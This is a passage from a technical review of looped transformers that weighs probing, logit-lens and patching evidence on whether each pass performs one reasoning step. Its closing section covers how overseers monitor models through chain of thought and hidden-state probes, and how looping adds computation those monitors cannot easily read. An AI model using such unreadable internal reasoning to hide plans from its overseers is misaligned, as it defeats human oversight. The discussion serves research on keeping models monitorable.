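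Every extra relation adds a sentence, though, so the additional layers might be processing a longer text rather than composing more relations. Testing stories of equal length, with irrelevant sentences in place of some of the steps, would distinguish these explanations. The lens also showed that judging by final answers alone can miss correct answers in earlier layers. Halfway through its later layers, Phi-4-Reasoning had up to 50% of the ten-step answers right, but only 10% at the output, often because it ranked a blank line to fill in above the correct answer.

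Looped models could adjust their depth explicitly. In one version of *Encode, Think, Decode*, a small network gives each token a value $w_t$ between 0 and 1 after every pass, and the token stops once

$$w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_t \ge 1 - \epsilon,$$

with $\epsilon$ around 0.01. Values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 would stop it after the third pass. On two reading tests this version beat the model with five fixed passes while using fewer on average. On the other tasks shown, it did about as well as a fixed model with a similar number of passes, so adapting the number saved little there.

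Shapiro tried to train a similar controller for the rule-following model. Even when the prompt stated the number of steps, the controller chose the right number of passes on only 9.1% of problems, barely better than picking one of the 12 options at random. The model solved 98.8% of the same problems when Shapiro set the number of passes. A looped model can therefore use added passes well even without a reliable way to choose how many to run.

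### What a successful loop shows about the original model

The blocks that these researchers chose all include layers near the middle of the stack.

| Study | Original model | Looped layers, counting from 0 | Position in the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koishekenov and colleagues | OLMo-2 1B | 7–10 of 16 | 44–69% |
| *From Growing to Looping* | Ordinary and grown, 1.7B | 8–11 or 12–15 of 24 | 33–50% or 50–67% |
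| McLeish and colleagues | TinyLlama | 10–17 of 22 | 45–82% |
| Shapiro | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6–17 of 24 | 25–75% |

This agrees with Ng's results from repeating layers without training, but it doesn't show that the middle layers did the reasoning before this training. Training on 50 billion tokens may change the weights enough to give a block a new role. Huginn's block started from random weights, so a loop can become useful even if its layers initially compute nothing meaningful.

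Middle blocks also have a practical advantage, because looping a block at either end of the stack would repeat some of the work of processing the input words or preparing a prediction on every pass. This alone could make the middle the best place for a loop, regardless of where the original model did its reasoning.

Shapiro's smaller version comes closest to testing what the original layers could already do. It froze all the original weights and trained only 6 million new ones, yet scored 83.8%, compared with 84.0% when the whole block could change. The original layers evidently supplied much of what the task needed, perhaps the ability to find a name in a list and read off its partner. But the looped block covers half the model's layers, and the new weights were explicitly trained on each step, so this result doesn't locate an existing chain of reasoning either.

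For a stronger test, researchers could first measure how much each block of the original model matters for multi-step questions, compared with single-step questions of the same length and format. They could then train every block to loop, using the same amount of computation for each. If the blocks that mattered most beforehand also gained most, the case that location matters would be much stronger. Researchers should also reset each block to random weights and repeat the training. If a block gained just as much after the reset, its original contents weren't the reason for the gain.

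## Whether each pass performs a step of reasoning

Repeating layers can improve a model's answers even if each pass doesn't perform one step of reasoning. On a question with four steps, a model that makes four passes might perform one step per pass, perform all four in the first pass, or gradually improve a guess. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these possibilities, so several researchers have trained small looped models on puzzles with known intermediate answers and looked for those answers in the hidden states.

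### What a loop can do in theory

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that a looped transformer can reproduce a chain of thought without writing it out. If an ordinary model with $L$ layers reads a prompt of $n$ tokens and writes $m$ tokens of reasoning, a looped model can give the same output after $m$ passes. Compared with the ordinary model, its block needs only a constant number of extra layers and attention heads, and the extra width of its hidden states grows with $\log(n+m)$.

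The proof adds $m$ blank tokens to the end of the prompt, one for each token of reasoning. The loop counts its passes. The first pass computes the first reasoning token at the end of the prompt, and attention moves it into the first blank position. The second pass uses it to compute the second token, and so on. Each pass updates only the position for its own token and resets the later ones.

In this construction, every pass performs exactly one step of the written reasoning, but only because the proof uses weights designed for that purpose. Training might never produce such weights. The blank tokens also give each intermediate result its own position, whereas a model that answers directly after a question has no such spare positions.

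A model can also solve a task efficiently by doing more than one step per pass. In the $p$-hop task, the model takes the last letter of a sequence, finds its previous occurrence, moves to the letter after that one, and repeats this $p$ times. Saunshi and colleagues show that a single layer can do this in $\lfloor \log_2 p \rfloor + 2$ passes, or 7 passes for 32 hops. Once each position holds the result of one hop, each further pass can double the length of the jumps by combining them in pairs, first into two-hop jumps, then into four-hop jumps, and so on.

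A one-layer model trained with 6 passes scored 99.5% on 32 hops, compared with 49.0% for one layer without a loop. Since it had fewer passes than hops, it can't have taken one hop per pass. A six-layer model with untied weights scored 99.6%, so the task required enough depth but not a loop.

### One walk around a cycle

To see what a trained loop does, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, used a puzzle about walking around a cycle. The prompt lists 16 arrows between numbered nodes in random order. Together the arrows form one closed cycle. The question gives a starting node and a number of hops, from 1 to 15. In one example, the model has to start at node 3 and make four hops:

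$$3 \to 11 \to 6 \to 2 \to 9$$

The answer is 9. Training never tells the model that it should pass through 11, 6 and 2.

The researchers compared a looped model that runs 4 layers 8 times with an untied model of 32 layers, which has eight times as many weights. They counted a training run as successful if the model reached at least 80% accuracy on every number of hops.

| Learning rate | Looped, 4 layers × 8 passes | Untied, 32 layers |
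|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.001, with extra feedback at layers 8, 16 and 24 | not tested | 2 of 5 |

Sesodia and colleagues conclude that looped models learn better than untied ones. The looped model does learn over a wider range of learning rates, but at each model's best rate the difference is one run out of five. Besides sharing weights, the looped model receives a marker for each pass and starts training with some of its weights at zero, while the untied models kept the usual starting weights. Three of four looped runs still succeeded without the markers, but the difference in starting weights could explain part of the gap.

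On a larger cycle of 32 nodes, neither model solved the full task. The looped model solved the first six hops in one of three runs and at most one hop in the other two. The untied model never solved more than the first hop.

The researchers then trained linear probes to read each node of the walk from the hidden state just before the answer. They counted a node as readable once the probe's selectivity reached 0.5. This table shows the first layer at which each node became readable on four-hop questions, with every layer application numbered from 1 to 32.

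| Model | Run | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, rate 0.0003 | 1 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| | 2 | 8 | 13 | 20 | 24 |
| | 3 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Untied, rate 0.0003 | 1 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| | 2 | 17 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| | 3 | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 |
| Untied, rate 0.001, extra feedback | 1 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 28 |
| | 2 | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |

Each pass is four layers long. In the first looped run, hop 1 becomes readable in the second pass, and the remaining nodes become readable at the ends of the third, fourth and fifth. Sesodia and colleagues call this pattern a staircase. In the untied model, nearly all the nodes become readable in the last eight layers, and in one run the third node becomes readable only after the answer does.

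The untied model may still be doing work during those 24 layers, because the probes read a single position and would miss any work at the positions that hold the arrows. The lower layers could, for example, combine arrows into longer jumps there. The extra feedback also produced a staircase in the untied model, so the pattern doesn't require shared weights.

### More or fewer passes than hops

If a loop always took one hop per pass, eight hops would need eight passes. Sesodia and colleagues tested this with three models, each with an effective depth of 32.

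| Layers in block | Passes | Progress on eight-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | About one hop per pass in two of three runs, with the answer readable by pass 12 |
| 4 | 8 | Two passes for the first hop, later two hops in one pass |
| 8 | 4 | Several hops in a pass, with the answer readable in the last pass |

The models divided the walk among the passes they had in training. They commonly took one hop per pass when they had enough passes, but the model with four passes still solved the puzzle.

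In the third run of the 16-pass model, a linear probe could never read the second to seventh nodes, even though the puzzle was designed to expose every step. The model still answered 99% of the eight-hop questions correctly. It may have stored the nodes in a form that the probe can't read, or used a method that doesn't visit them one by one.

One of the other 16-pass runs provides good evidence that the model walked through the nodes in between. On a 16-node cycle, 12 hops forwards and 4 hops backwards end at the same node. The model took the longer forward route. Probes recovered all 12 nodes on it with a selectivity of 0.92 to 0.96, while nodes on the backward route reached only 0.29.

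### Whether the model uses the nodes it reaches

Probes can't show that later passes use the nodes. Sesodia and colleagues first checked for this use with the logit lens. In one run of the eight-pass model, stopping after pass 4 gave the fourth node a probability of 0.53, and stopping after pass 7 gave the seventh node a probability of 1.00. But the lens showed the walk node by node in only one run for each number of passes. In the other runs, it showed only the final answer.

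They also used activation patching, with a second prompt (the donor) that had the same cycle but a different starting node. After a chosen pass, they copied the donor's hidden states at the last position of the question and the first digit of the answer into the original run. In two of the three main runs, copying after the second pass or later always produced the donor's answer. In the third, this happened only from the sixth pass on.

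The copied states therefore determine the answer, but they do not necessarily contain the current node. They could contain the donor's starting node and the number of hops, leaving the whole walk for later passes, or they could contain an answer the model has already worked out.

A stricter test uses a donor with a different cycle but the same starting node. Suppose the donor has reached node 6 after two hops. If the remaining passes continue from the current node, they should follow the original prompt's arrows from 6 and usually end at a node that is the answer to neither prompt. This happened more often than chance in only one of five runs of the eight-pass model (19%, against 6% by chance) and in none of the runs of the 16-pass model.

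This failure considerably weakens the claim that the loop repeats a simple "move to the next node" operation. The claim could still be right if the state stores a location in the prompt rather than the name of a node. The two prompts list their arrows in different orders, so a copied location would point to the wrong arrow. A test of this would keep the starting nodes in the same order in both prompts and change only the destinations.

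### How training sets the pace

Zhang and colleagues' study of small looped transformers, which showed that skipping a pass after convergence is uninformative, also measured progress before convergence. In its main tasks, the model reads a list of rearrangements, such as ways to shuffle four objects, and at every position must give the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. The researchers counted how many more positions became correct on each pass.

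For lists of length $n$ and $T$ training passes, the number of positions per pass was close to

$$v \approx \frac{n}{T}.$$

| Passes in training | Positions per pass required | Positions per pass measured |
|---|---|---|
| $2n$ | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| $n$ | 1 | 1.00 |
| $n/2$ | 2 | 2.00 |
| $n/4$ | 4 | 4.00 |

A model that trains with 32 passes on 32 items therefore resolves one item per pass, and one that trains with 8 passes resolves four, which is about the minimum each needs to finish in the passes it has. As in the cycle walk, the rate of one step per pass came from the number of passes in training, not from looping itself.

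When Zhang and colleagues replaced the state at one position partway through a run, the effect spread only to later positions that the model had not yet resolved. This is causal evidence that the computation is ordered. Extra passes could also finish an incomplete computation, but too many lowered accuracy. On lists of length 32, one group of models reached 69% accuracy with 8 passes, 97% with 16 and 78% with 48.

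The odd-or-even task is one exception to the rule. Models resolved at least 1 to 1.5 positions per pass however many passes they had, probably because combining a few bits takes no more work than processing one. These tasks also require an answer at every position, so training rewards every intermediate value. That makes orderly progress more likely than in the cycle walk, where training gives no feedback on the intermediate nodes.

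Zhang and colleagues argue that weight sharing steers training towards this serial method. When they compared models with equal numbers of weights, those with three or more distinct sets of layers failed to learn the harder rearrangement task. But giving an untied model the same number of weights meant making each layer much smaller. When they kept the width equal instead, the untied model scored 15% on lists of 64 and the looped one 10%, so the case for weight sharing depends on which comparison is fairer.

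### How the same weights do different things

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, found that the pace can vary between models with identical designs. They trained 12 models to walk eight hops on ten-node graphs in eight passes through a two-layer block, with feedback only on the final answer. After each pass, they applied the output head to see which node scored highest.

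Five models moved one node per pass after the first pass. Two moved two nodes per pass and then stayed at the answer for the remaining passes. Another seemed to jump seven nodes in one pass. The formula $v \approx n/T$ would give one node per pass for all these models. The seven-node jump may be misleading, since the output head can miss nodes that the hidden state contains, but the two-node pace is harder to explain this way.

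The weights don't change between passes, so the hidden state that enters the block must determine what the block does. To test this, the researchers froze the block $F$ and trained a linear map $J$ to adjust the state before one additional pass:

$$h_{t+1} = F(J(h_t))$$

The map changes each token's state separately, so the block still has to look up arrows elsewhere in the prompt. One version of $J$ learned to make the next pass move one node beyond the answer, and another learned to make it move two. On new graphs, the first version raised the share of one-node moves from 48.2% to 99.6%, and the second produced two-node moves 98.2% of the time.

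The researchers traced much of this effect to attention. A head's attention pattern determines which positions it reads, and its values are the information it reads from them. Suppose one run is at node C and its prompt contains the arrow C → D. Another run is at node A and its prompt contains A → B and C → E. If the second run receives the first run's attention pattern, it should read the arrow from C in its own prompt and answer E. If it receives the head's whole output, it should answer D. The model gave the predicted answer in 77.8% of cases when it received only the pattern and in 80.9% when it received the whole output.

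Giving the one-node run the attention patterns of the two-node run raised two-node answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse exchange raised one-node answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. The hidden state therefore determines which move the model makes largely through its effect on attention.

This mechanism may not be typical, because the researchers tested three models they had selected for showing both kinds of move. The control also weakened with repeated use. In one of these models, applying the one-node map twice gave the right node 93.6% of the time, but a third application lowered this to about 56%, and by the eighth the model did no better than guessing.

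How reliably the maps produced each move depended on how the model was trained. In each of five matched pairs, one model received feedback only on its final answer, and the other was trained to advance one node on every pass. With new maps, the models trained step by step made the one-node move 100% of the time and the two-node move 13.2% of the time. The models trained only on the final answer made these moves 66.5% and 50.5% of the time. Wu and colleagues reasonably conclude that the maps mostly select operations the block has already learned.

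### Combining facts stored in the weights

All these puzzles provide the necessary facts in the prompt. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, instead trained small models to remember 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities. The training data also included two-step questions drawn from most of these facts, but 5% of the facts appeared only on their own. The researchers then tested the models on two-step questions about that 5%.

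A four-layer block with two passes learned to answer many of them, and four passes made learning much faster. An untied eight-layer model, which applies as many layers as the two-pass model but has twice the layer weights, never answered any correctly. The logit lens could recover its intermediate entity, so the first step worked. The second fact was apparently not available in the layers after that, because training had never required it there.

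Back-patching left open whether a second pass through earlier layers helps by adding computation or by giving access to the facts stored there. In this experiment the amount of computation was the same, so access to the same weights is the better explanation. However, the models were small and learned only this task, and a large language model may store common facts in several places.

Kohli and colleagues also tested longer chains. A model trained with eight passes learned chains of up to 16 hops, or two hops per pass. With eight passes, it failed on longer chains, but extra passes let it reach 24 hops. Longer chains therefore needed more passes, although a pass didn't correspond to a single hop.

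As the models made more passes, the correct answer's lead over the next-best one grew, peaked and then shrank. One model stopped benefiting after about 15 passes.

### Little sign of steps in Huginn

Lu and colleagues also used their arithmetic questions to look for latent reasoning steps in Huginn, which was trained on ordinary text. They told it to answer immediately. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If Huginn calculated these in order, 6 should become a likely token before 7 does.

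Huginn answered only 19% of the 2,000 questions correctly. Lu and colleagues selected 67 of the questions it got right, in which the intermediate result and the answer were different single digits. Using the logit lens and the coda lens, they ranked both digits against the rest of the vocabulary after every pass. Both rose quickly in the first few passes, and the answer generally ranked above the intermediate result. Around the sixth pass, the intermediate result ranked above the answer in most examples. They suggest that the model might be reconsidering its answer at that point, but they found no clear sequence of steps.

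More passes also barely improved Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K when it had to answer without written working, so they were a poor substitute for writing out the steps. Accuracy rose from 3.1% with 4 passes to 4.9% with 32 and then levelled off. With written working, it was 24.9% under the same strict scoring.

### Stronger evidence in Ouro

*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (Mu and Wang, 2026) provides better evidence that later passes help Ouro models combine facts. The study used short scenes with lines such as "Bob has box D" and "Box D contains blue." The two-step question asks for the colour in Bob's box. Between the first and third passes, accuracy on this question rose from 58.3% to 93.8% in Ouro 1.4B and from 65.3% to 99.5% in Ouro 2.6B. Both models already scored at least 95% after the first pass on questions that needed only one of the two facts, so most of the improvement was in combining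 them.

Mu and Wang copied every attention head's query, the vector that determines where the head reads from, at the end of the question from the third pass into the first. Of the early mistakes that the model would later have fixed, this corrected 89.8% in the smaller model and 96.9% in the larger one. Queries from another question corrected 23.7% and 20.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four colours. Unlike the back-patching results, these rates don't depend on picking the best layers for each question, because Mu and Wang fixed their main setting in advance.

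Swapping the queries between two scenes in which the same person had different boxes tested what the queries carried. If the donor scene gives Bob box D and the receiving scene gives him box A, a query that carries the intermediate result should make the model name the colour that box D has in the receiving scene. This was the most common outcome, at 45.0% and 48.0%. The model gave the donor scene's answer only 13.3% and 8.2% of the time.

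So the queries seem to encode where to look more often than a finished answer. But they may not always identify the box by name. In Ouro 2.6B, 34.8% of answers matched the colour on the same line of the prompt as the donor's answer, which suggests the model partly relies on location. The effects were also smaller on natural questions, where the transferred queries helped only the larger model and the exchange no longer redirected it to the donor's intermediate result. The experiment also does not show on which pass Ouro works out which box to use.

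The evidence for arithmetic is much weaker. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) found that Ouro 1.4B's accuracy on GSM8K without written working rose from 6.5% after one pass to 23% after four, with almost all of the gain on the second pass. Merin also found a faint trace in the model of an unwritten sum that was part of a longer calculation. Replacing that trace with one from another problem changed the answer as expected in only 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement. There is therefore little evidence that the model uses this trace, though it may use the sum elsewhere or in another form.

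### Why Huginn and the small models differ

Part of the difference may come from how researchers read the states. Lu and colleagues used only lenses, and in the cycle walk the logit lens missed most of the staircases that probes could read. Even probes can miss a lot. Merin changed a single digit in a question and looked for it in Ouro 1.4B's state at the end of the prompt. Merin recovered the digit 92 to 97% of the time by comparing otherwise identical prompts, but only 15 to 23% of the time with a standard probe, which sees one prompt at a time (chance was 10%). Since a digit copied straight from the question is this hard to read, failing to find a computed digit is only weak evidence that it is absent.

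A probe can also suggest a step that the model didn't perform. If it appears to find an intermediate sum, it may be computing that sum from traces of the two numbers. Every word or digit that Merin varied left a trace at the end of the prompt, even a colour in an irrelevant sentence. The same objection applies in principle to the arrows in the cycle walk, though a linear probe would have difficulty following several shuffled arrows by itself.

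Sesodia and colleagues suggest another cause. Their models always trained with the same number of passes and could learn to fit their computation to that number, while Huginn's number of passes changed at every training step. Kohli and colleagues trained a model with a number of passes that varied between 2 and 8, and it handled chains of up to 19 hops, as many as the model that always used 8. This is evidence against Sesodia and colleagues' suggestion being the full explanation. But Huginn averaged 32 passes, and its training backpropagated through only the last eight. That may favour a block that improves whatever state it receives over one that carries out a fixed sequence from the start.

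Training data probably matters as well. The small models were trained on huge numbers of questions that required several steps of reasoning before the next token. Ordinary text rarely requires this, and when a problem is hard, the text often includes the working, so a model can learn to write the steps instead of doing them internally. Ouro was also trained mostly on general text, and its later passes still helped with two-step questions, so a lack of suitable training questions can't fully explain the difference, though Ouro was trained on nearly ten times as many tokens as Huginn.

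The simplest explanation is that Huginn is bad at this arithmetic. It gets 81% of the questions wrong, so it may have no reliable method to find. Some of the 67 selected answers could be lucky guesses or familiar sums, which wouldn't require computing the 6 in 2 × 3 + 1. The study is reasonable evidence that Huginn doesn't routinely calculate in clear steps, but much weaker evidence about looped models that can do the task.

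A better test would use a looped language model that answers nearly all such questions correctly. Between two passes, researchers could replace the model's internal representation of 6 with that of 5 and check whether the answer changes from 7 to 6. Lu and colleagues recommend activation patching as a next step.

### What an overseer could read from a loop

People who monitor a language model for dangerous plans or deception can read its chain of thought, but they can't read its hidden states in the same way. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) argues that models should be much easier to monitor on tasks that need long chains of reasoning if they can do little of that reasoning outside the chain of thought. Looping lengthens the computation a model can perform before it writes the next token.

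Counting passes would be a poor way to estimate how many hidden steps a model has taken, so an overseer would have to read the model's states. In the cycle walk, one model made eight hops in four passes, while two of Wu and colleagues' models reached the answer after five of their eight passes and kept it for the rest.

Probes could do this in the cycle walk because the researchers knew every correct node and could train a probe to detect it. In ordinary use, an overseer often won't know which intermediate conclusions to look for. Training could instead make a model's states readable. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes a method that trains a decoder alongside the model and matches each latent state to a written reasoning step. Wu and colleagues' results suggest a possible drawback, since the models they trained to take one step per pass were worse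 at larger moves.

It may be easier to tell whether a model's reasoning is going well than to read the reasoning itself. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) trained probes on a version of Ouro 2.6B to predict whether its answer would be correct, using the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, before it had stated an answer. Probes trained on the second or third pass worked on the fourth with no measurable loss in performance. An overseer could therefore check different passes with the same probe, but a warning that an answer is probably wrong doesn't explain what the model is planning.

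In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) compared such probes with Ouro's stated judgements. The model stated whether a response was safe or whether a mathematical answer was correct, and linear probes predicted the same thing from its hidden states. As the number of passes rose from 1 to 8, the stated judgements generally became more accurate, while the probes slowly became less accurate. The gap between them therefore narrowed partly because the hidden states became harder for the probes to decode.

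Two features of the experiment may exaggerate this loss. The probes read only the layer 80% of the way through the block, so the information could have moved to another layer. Ouro was trained with four passes, so some of the decline may come from the unfamiliar states it produces on passes after the fourth.

Chen, Liu and Shao also tested whether Ouro could report on its own hidden states. They added a vector for one of 50 concepts during a single pass, then asked the model whether it detected an inserted thought and what the thought was about. Ouro was more likely to detect the insertion when it came close to the last pass, but became better at naming the concept only when the insertion came during the last pass. An overseer who only asked the model what it was thinking could therefore miss what happened on earlier passes.

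Even the correct reports may not involve introspection. Adding a vector for "ocean" shortly before the output could make the word "ocean" more likely whatever the question. The researchers subtracted false alarms from the detection scores, but this doesn't rule out the possibility that the vector led the model to name the right word in this way. A useful control would be to ask an unrelated question after the same insertion. If "ocean" appeared just as often in those answers, naming it when asked about inserted thoughts would be no evidence that the model had examined its own state.
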